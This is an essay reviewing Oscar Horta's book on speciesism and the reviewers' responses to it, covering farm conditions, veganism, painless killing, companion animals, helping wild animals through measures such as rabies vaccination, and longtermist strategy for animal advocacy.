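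Reviewers disagree about how fair the chapter is. Villamor Iglesias praises Horta for describing everyday conditions and avoiding the bloodiest cases. Sandøe agrees that there is much to criticise on farms, but fears that Horta's exaggerations will backfire. He objects that Horta describes calves in veal crates without mentioning that the EU has banned these since 2007. He also complains that Horta presents horrible deaths after failed stunning as common. Sandøe is sure that they are not, at least in the EU, where government-appointed inspectors oversee slaughter. Finally, he disputes Horta's claim that "castration makes animals grow faster" (p. 57 of the English edition).

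The complaint about veal is fair for European readers, but an EU ban doesn't stop farmers elsewhere from using crates. On stunning, Sandøe relies on his own confidence and the presence of inspectors, and gives no failure rate. Lariguet's review does offer him some support. Lariguet came away from the 2017 edition thinking that many farms kill pigs by throwing them alive into boiling water. Slaughterhouses normally stun and bleed pigs before scalding them, so a pig reaches the water alive only when something has gone wrong. If a reader as attentive as Lariguet mistook this failure for the normal method, Horta probably didn't make the difference clear enough. The mistake about castration, if Sandøe is right, is embarrassing but matters little to the argument, because castration can hurt an animal whatever its effect on growth.

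None of these corrections concerns chickens, and none would make a typical factory farm a good place to live, so they don't refute Horta's main argument. They do more to weaken his claim that many farmed lives are worse than no life at all, because that claim depends on how bad conditions are and how often things go wrong. Readers who have never seen a farm must also take much of chapter 3 on trust, and if they discover one mistake, they may doubt the rest.

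### Veganism and health

Horta doesn't think present laws do much to solve these problems. According to Olalde Vázquez, Horta considers existing animal protection minimal because it still treats animals as resources for satisfying human interests. Horta proposes that readers become vegan. In the 2017 edition, he defines veganism as not harming animals, either directly or by consuming goods and services of animal origin. Vegans in this sense avoid hunting, fishing and animal circuses as well as meat, milk and eggs. They also accept that customers share responsibility with the farmers and slaughterhouse workers who supply what they buy.

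Taken literally, this definition is demanding, since nobody can eat without causing some harm to animals. Horta's English wording, which Sandøe quotes, is about not "participating in practices that make animals suffer or die". Even this could cover growing vegetables if farmers kill insects to protect them. A workable version needs some limit, such as avoiding harm only where there is a reasonable alternative.

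According to Rozas's review, Horta concludes in chapter 5 that living as a vegan is simple and does not damage health. Lariguet, who continues to eat meat, finds the evidence on nutrition fairly solid, though neither reviewer is a nutritionist. Vegans do have to get vitamin B12 from supplements or fortified food, because unfortified plant foods are not a reliable source. Horta's argument requires only that people can live well on a vegan diet, not that the diet is healthier than every other. Luna Hernández mentions that some people give up animal products in the hope of avoiding cancer or diabetes, but the main reason remains what happens to the animals.

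Horta also answers common objections, such as that animals do not care about us and that lions eat other animals. He replies that newborn babies don't care about us either, and that we do not normally copy lions when we decide how to behave. People also ask about an island with nothing to eat but animals, which is as far from our ordinary choices as the desert case.

### Painless killing after a good life

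Some readers will reject factory farming but see nothing wrong with raising cattle well on pasture and killing them painlessly. Horta argues at length that such farming is unrealistic, and says it would be wrong in any case because even painless killing harms an animal by taking away the good experiences it would have had. He adds that we would not accept a system that killed people for their organs, however well it treated them beforehand.

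Defenders of pasture farming can reply that without it the cattle would never have existed. According to Sandøe, Peter Singer accepted practices that give animals good lives and kill them painlessly, provided the animals would not otherwise have existed. Horta rejects these practices because we would reject them if they were applied to humans. His comparison is a good answer to the point about existence. If a clinic created children for their organs, gave them twenty happy years and then killed them, we would condemn the killing even though the children owed their lives to the scheme.

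Sandøe replies that humans and typical farm animals may differ in a relevant way, such as in their ability to make long-term plans and fear for the future. If so, treating them differently need not be speciesist, and he regrets that Horta does not discuss this.

The argument from species overlap provides much of the missing answer. Some humans make no long-term plans either, and we would not raise them for their organs. For humans who will never be able to plan, Sandøe would need something like Kagan's claim that it matters what someone *could* have become.

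He could also make the more modest claim that death is worse for those who have plans. Horta can agree, as in the case of the child and the cow. But the cow still loses whatever good years she had left, and the extra pleasure of eating beef instead of another meal seems a poor reason to take them from her. Singer's permissive view appeals most to someone who counts only total happiness, because a new calf can replace the dead cow. By that reasoning, a happy human could be replaceable too. Sandøe is right, though, that Horta says little about promoting good experiences, and a full reply would have to address whether the loss of happy herds counts against ending pasture farming.

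### Cats, rats, laboratories and the poor

Sandøe thinks Horta makes veganism look easier than it is by choosing examples such as circuses and hunting. Rats in the house are a harder case. Sandøe thinks we should try to keep them out but may kill those that get in, as humanely as possible, because they threaten health and livelihoods. Forbidding this seems extreme to him, and Horta mentions killing in self-defence only briefly. The book's principles leave room for Sandøe's view. We may sometimes use force against a human who endangers us through no fault of their own, if there is no gentler way to stop them. The same could apply to a dangerous rat, but not to a harmless one in the garden.

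Sandøe points out that cats are strict carnivores and need animal products to stay healthy. The red button is not a good model for feeding them, because a person who feeds a cat causes other animals to die for the cat's sake and not for her own pleasure. Letting a cat roam creates a further conflict, because it gives the cat a richer life but puts other animals at risk. According to Sandøe, Horta does not address these dilemmas. Horta's principles seem to count against breeding more cats, since each will eat many animals, but they don't settle what an owner should do about the cat she already has.

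Horta briefly discusses dogs in chapter 6. He writes that only a minority have happy lives and that many suffer abandonment, puppy mills or life on a short rope (p. 138 of the English edition), but he gives no references. Sandøe, who works with data on companion dogs in the Global North, calls this a clear exaggeration. The two may have different dogs in mind, since Horta is describing the overall situation, but he should still give evidence for so large a claim. Sandøe also asks whether we should stop having children because many of them suffer. We wouldn't conclude that, so the suffering of some dogs isn't enough to show that people should stop keeping dogs, though it could justify closing puppy mills.

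Horta's principles appear to forbid medical experiments on animals even when no other method works, and so there is no equivalent of the blue button. Lariguet also asks what Horta would say if robots could replace laboratory rats but made research, and therefore treatment, more expensive. Horta could hardly accept higher costs alone as a reason to keep using rats, since we would not experiment on unwilling humans to make medicine cheaper.

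Lariguet's last question is about poverty. He writes from Córdoba, Argentina, where he finds few vegan alternatives, some of them expensive, though he admits that this is a weak objection. His more serious point is that asking poor people to be vegan may go beyond what morality can require, and that progress for animals may have to wait until there is less poverty. The first claim is consistent with the button example, since Horta assumes that a blue button is available. The second does not follow, because people who can already afford other food have no reason to wait for poverty to fall before they change what they eat.

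Lariguet also says that he fails to stop eating meat, even though he understands Horta's reasons and is willing to suppose that he accepts them. Horta says that stopping takes a "small effort of will", but Lariguet doubts that the effort is small for people who grew up with meat as part of their culture. He suggests that the trouble may be weakness of will more than mistaken belief. This counts against Horta's hopes of changing behaviour through argument and empathy, though it does not justify eating meat, any more than a habit of pressing red buttons would justify pressing another. A reader like Lariguet has already heard the arguments, and may need better vegan food nearby or friends who eat it.

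## Vaccinated foxes and culled ducks: helping wild and future animals

In chapter 6, which he expanded for the 2022 editions, Horta says that a reader who has become vegan should also help animals with troubles she did nothing to cause. Lariguet finds that the 2017 book already included both a duty not to harm animals and a duty to benefit them where this takes no great sacrifice. Soto connects these duties with two traditional maxims, the Silver Rule (do no harm to others) and the Golden Rule (do good to them).

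As Sandøe reports, Horta argues for helping wild animals by comparing it with foreign aid. Most people think that rich countries should help poor ones fight disease and other serious problems, whether or not the rich countries caused them. Horta concludes that we have a similar duty to wild animals, and that denying this would be speciesist. Most people who worry about wild animals' welfare worry only about harm caused by humans, so his conclusion goes much further.

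Someone who thinks that rich countries owe poor ones only compensation for past damage can reject the comparison. Anyone else who rejects it needs to find a relevant difference between the two cases. People in poor countries can say what help they want, and curing one child of malaria doesn't hurt other children, whereas saving a fox is bad for the rabbits it will eat. These differences affect which kinds of help make sense, but they don't make an animal's suffering any less of a reason to help. In *Helping Animals*, the philosopher Catia Faria (2022) includes similar limits in the duty to help, assuming that suffering is bad and that we ought to prevent or relieve it if we can do so without causing more harm or giving up anything of similar importance. The question is then whether any help for wild animals meets those conditions.

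### Rabies baits in an Alpine valley

Horta's main example is the vaccination of foxes against rabies, a deadly virus that wild animals can pass to pets, livestock and people. Governments used to fight it by hunting and poisoning foxes and other carriers, which according to Animal Ethics did not control the disease. Vaccination was difficult because nobody can inject a whole population of wild foxes. The website History of Vaccines describes one early device, the Vac-Trap, which injected any animal that stepped on it. It was expensive, often missed, and could have injected a person. In the 1970s, researchers worked on a vaccine that foxes would eat. They put a modified strain of the virus into baits and spread them through an Alpine valley.

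Other programmes followed over much larger areas. In a podcast interview with the Sentience Institute, Horta says that vaccination has eradicated rabies from very large parts of Europe and North America. Animal Ethics writes more cautiously that it has greatly reduced the disease over large areas. The programmes were mostly meant to protect humans and their pets, as Horta (2018) points out in *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering*, but they also spared many foxes a painful death.

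Horta infers that we can already help wild animals on a large scale, and that if we vaccinate them for our own sake, we should be willing to do it for theirs. The fox vaccinations show that such help is possible, at least against a disease with a vaccine that animals will eat. But Horta needs the comparison with foreign aid to argue that we should pay for it when humans gain nothing.

The foxes' gain is also harder to measure than people's. A fox that does not die of rabies will die of something else, and if more foxes survive, some may starve. Horta tells the Sentience Institute that feeding or curing animals may only postpone their suffering if their numbers then grow, and he recommends combining such help with contraception.

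Horta also mentions brucellosis, the disease that led to the decision to kill Teresa. In the Yellowstone area of the United States, people were killing wild animals to stop them from passing it to livestock, and Animal Ethics was considering a campaign to vaccinate animals such as bison instead. He would choose such projects more because they encourage research and show the public that help is possible than because of the number of animals they help.

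### The idyllic view of nature

Many people doubt that wild animals need help. Horta calls the belief that these animals generally live good lives the "idyllic view of nature." According to Rozas, Horta replies in the book that life in the wild is full of hunger, thirst, disease, extreme weather, natural disasters and conflict. This shows that many animals suffer, but a deer that goes hungry in winter may still have a good life overall.

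Horta has a more ambitious argument, which comes from his academic papers, above all "Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes" (2010). Reviewers of the book don't mention it. Suppose a pair of animals has *n* young over a lifetime. If the population is stable, on average two of them survive to replace their parents and *n* − 2 do not. That is half the young if the pair has four, and 99.98% if it lays 10,000 eggs. Most animals have large numbers of young, and those that die early often starve or die in some other painful way before they have much chance to enjoy anything. Horta concludes that most wild animals probably experience more suffering than happiness.

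The arithmetic is correct, but it counts deaths, not suffering. An egg that a predator eats before the embryo can feel anything does not suffer. Horta accepts that much depends on when young animals become sentient, but replies that many die after that point. It also matters how bad each death is. Suppose a pair has 1,000 sentient young, and the two survivors have good lives. Suffering outweighs happiness in this family only if the 998 early deaths are, on average, more than 1/499 as bad as a survivor's whole life is good. That seems likely for a starving chick, but nobody knows how to make the comparison for a newly hatched fish. Horta admits that his conclusion is speculative. He is more confident that most individual animals have bad lives than that suffering exceeds happiness in total, because animals with good lives tend to live longer.

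The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who made a similar argument in 1995, co-wrote a 2019 paper that leaves the question open. Horta objects that the paper treats pain and pleasure as equally easy for evolution to produce, when in our own lives pain comes much more easily. Our own lives are weak evidence about fish, but Horta also says that the duty to help does not depend on the answer. We help people in distress even though we think most human lives are good, and we can do the same for animals. The population argument therefore matters mainly for judging how large the problem is and whether we should want more or fewer wild animals.

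### Ducks, horses and wolves

Conservationists also intervene in nature, but often for the sake of a species or an ecosystem. Ruddy ducks come from the Americas. Some escaped from collections in Britain and spread to mainland Europe, where they interbreed with the endangered white-headed duck, so governments have had the ruddy ducks shot. Feral horses in North America descend from domestic horses, and conservationists object that they overgraze dry land that native animals depend on. *Threat*, a review of measures to protect wild mammals, lists the general reasons for controlling introduced species: they may eat native animals, compete with them, alter their habitat or infect them with new diseases.

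Horta considers killing the ducks and horses indefensible. He writes that "something is being done to animals that would never be done to humans" (p. 147 of the English edition). His objection is most convincing for the ducks. A hybrid duck is not worse off for being a hybrid, so the shooting protects a kind of duck, not the welfare of any duck. A conservationist can answer that a species is worth preserving in itself, as a great painting is. Horta says species and ecosystems cannot suffer, which is true but does not show they have no value. His comparison with humans is a better reply, because we would not kill people to save a painting or to stop two human populations from mixing.

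The horses are a harder case, since overgrazing can leave both them and other animals without food. Sandøe regrets that Horta does not discuss killing some animals to improve overall animal welfare. Contraception might make killing unnecessary, and Horta says that Animal Ethics has been researching its use for large herbivores such as elk. Horta might also dispute that heavy grazing is bad for animals. He tells the Sentience Institute that protecting elephants may reduce suffering, because they eat plants that would otherwise feed huge numbers of small, short-lived animals. If so, the same could be true of horses, and what conservationists call damage would sometimes be better for animals. Horta wants more research before anyone acts on this idea.

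Rozas reports that Horta also objects to reintroducing predators. Horta gave his reasons in *【豆腐国际】Vol.01 Oscar Horta(西班牙道德哲学家)* (Q and Jojo, 2025), an episode of a vegan podcast from China. Relocated wolves are taken from their families and left somewhere unfamiliar. They then kill other animals, and the prey that survive eat less well because they have to keep watch. Horta doesn't think protecting a habitat always helps the animals in it, either. If a population spreads into an area where conditions are barely good enough, a bad year may kill all the newcomers.

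Horta says that this doesn't commit him to killing wild animals wherever their lives are bad, because their numbers can fall without a cull. He imagines a pair with 800,000 sentient young, of whom two normally survive. If only one survives, the population halves in a generation, with one extra death per pair. From then on there are half as many pairs, and so about half as many early deaths.

### Side effects and independence

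A common objection to helping wild animals is that ecosystems are so complicated that we may do more harm than good. Horta gives several answers in his interview with the Sentience Institute. Unexpected effects may be good as well as bad. People who raise the objection also tend to underestimate how bad things already are for wild animals, and they seldom raise it when conservationists intervene. Some measures, such as vaccination, have also been in use for decades.

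Experience with vaccination is the best of these answers, but it supports only measures that people have already tried, not redesigning whole ecosystems. Unexpected effects may be good, but that is little reassurance to someone who doesn't know whether to expect good or bad ones. If people are too relaxed about the side effects of conservation, they could correct this by taking more care there, rather than by lowering their standards for helping animals.

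Others object that wild animals are independent and that we should leave them to run their own lives. Horta compares them with young children, for whom we make the choices we think they would make if they understood the situation. An injured animal may fight its rescuer because it mistakes the rescue for an attack, but it still wants the pain to stop. The comparison is persuasive for a single injured animal, but it is less clear what thousands of animals would choose if a measure helped some and harmed others. Horta treats that as a separate problem about how to weigh their interests.

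The political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka make a more developed case for independence in *Zoopolis*, where they argue that wild animals form something like sovereign nations. Horta tells Q and Jojo that he dislikes this model even for humans, since he sees no reason to care more about a neighbour than about someone in China. He adds that many animals form no political communities. A defender of sovereignty could answer that outsiders often govern badly even when they mean well, so a rule against interfering may protect animals in practice. But a rule with that purpose should allow exceptions for help that we know works, and rabies baits would be a good candidate.

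### Animals who do not exist yet

Most of the animals we can affect have not been born. According to Rozas, Horta concludes from this that the best way to help animals may be to persuade people to reject speciesism, so that there will be fewer speciesists in the future. The conclusion follows if future animals matter as much as present ones, if there will be far more of them, and if we can change attitudes now in a way that lasts. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because we can't observe what a lecture on speciesism will do for animals in two hundred years the way we can observe the result of freeing a trapped deer.

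Horta develops the argument in *Animals and Longtermism* (2024), written with Rozas, who reviewed his book. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Horta and Rozas argue that it requires only the beliefs that we can influence the far future and that what happens then is very important. Neither belief is about humans in particular, though many people define longtermism as concern for the future of humanity. They cite estimates that humans kill more than 80 billion land vertebrates and two trillion aquatic vertebrates a year, along with up to tens of trillions of sentient invertebrates.

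"Making a Stand for Animals" describes several ways the future could be worse for animals. The human population may grow, people may eat more animal products, and farmers may switch to smaller animals such as insects. Even if fewer animals suffer at any one time, the total could become enormous if farming continues long enough. Genetic engineers might create animals that feel less pain, which would make it easier to use them in ways that would otherwise hurt them. If the change failed, people might not notice that the animals were suffering.

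Wild animals may become more numerous too. As cold regions warm, animals will move in, and Horta and Rozas expect those that have many young to spread fastest. The number of land animals could therefore rise even as the number of species falls. People might also take animals to other planets. In 2019 an Israeli spacecraft carrying tardigrades, which are tiny, hardy invertebrates, crashed on the Moon. Horta and Rozas admit that this spread beyond Earth is speculative and give no probabilities. They argue that so much suffering could result that even a modest risk deserves attention.

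Their paper discusses AI only briefly. They expect it to make animal farming more profitable and to help people design new ways of using animals, and they add in a note that digital minds would deserve consideration if sentient. Horta gave AI more weight in 2025, when he told Q and Jojo that AI systems might lock in present attitudes to animals, and that there may still be time to stop them from inheriting speciesism.

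Horta and Rozas argue that moral progress for animals depends on people promoting it, so we can't treat expected progress as a reason to stop. This is a good answer to optimists who think technical and moral progress will solve these problems anyway, though it doesn't show that what activists do today will still matter centuries from now.

Horta illustrates his strategy for Q and Jojo with a choice. You can either get ten people to give up animal products for good, for reasons unrelated to animals, such as health, or convince ten people that speciesism is wrong, although they go on eating meat. He says you should choose the first option only if the world were about to end. Otherwise he thinks the change of diet is "just a dead end", whereas the people who reject speciesism will talk to others and may start a movement.

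Horta is too quick to call the change of diet a dead end. Someone who eats vegan food for her health still shows others that it is possible, and he thinks this is one way vegans influence people. Also, people who keep eating meat against their principles may give up those principles.

Horta's evidence comes from his own talks, probably hundreds of them. In Sentience Institute's *Oscar Horta of the University of Santiago de Compostela* (2020), the second part of a podcast interview, he says that most listeners accept his arguments against speciesism when he starts with them, and object only when he turns to the use of animals. If he starts with the use of animals, they resist both. He calls this evidence anecdotal. His experience suggests a good order for a lecture, but it doesn't show that listeners keep their new beliefs or pass them on. It is also unclear whether persuading people one at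 a time is enough to reduce the use of animals. Horta and Rozas note that world population and the consumption of animal products per person have both risen in recent decades, although the share of vegans has grown.

### Sandøe on tone and gradual reform

The closing chapters put off Sandøe, one of the book's most careful readers, who finds them lofty and moralistic, with too much talk of "them" and "us". This matters because persuasion is central to Horta's strategy. Sandøe quotes Horta's call for readers to put themselves "on the right side of history" by giving up "the prejudices and moral myopia of our time" (p. 167). He also quotes a passage where Horta says that many people accept speciesism because others do, and that we should think for ourselves (p. 156).

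The passage about thinking for ourselves is easier to defend than Sandøe suggests. Horta describes a bias towards agreeing with the majority, and Rozas reports that he also warns activists about their own biases, such as choosing the cause they find most appealing. The line about history is harder to defend, because in it Horta gives no reason to change and tells doubtful readers that they are on the wrong side. He was more tactful when he advised Q and Jojo to introduce people to concern for insects with butterflies or bees rather than cockroaches.

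Sandøe also complains that Horta gives no balanced discussion of gradual reform. Sandøe points out that the campaign group PETA wants a vegan world but still works for better conditions on farms, and that Peter Singer also supports step-by-step change. He expects animal welfare scientists to prioritize the vast numbers of animals that people will keep using for the foreseeable future.

Horta is open to small steps. He told Q and Jojo that it would be "a huge step" if the Chinese government stated that animal welfare was a concern, even if it did little to enforce this. He said activists debating welfare reforms should ask which measures are most cost-effective in each place, instead of arguing about whether reform is good or bad in general. He also told them it is a mistake to run a campaign just because it would do some good, when another might do more.

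By that standard, Sandøe's complaint is fair. A reader who wants to do the most good needs to know how reforms compare with arguments against speciesism. A ban on cages, for example, would help hens within a few years. It might also teach people that hens' interests count, or it might make them more comfortable about eating eggs. Horta's strategy depends on which of these effects is larger, so a discussion of it would have helped readers choose which campaign to support.
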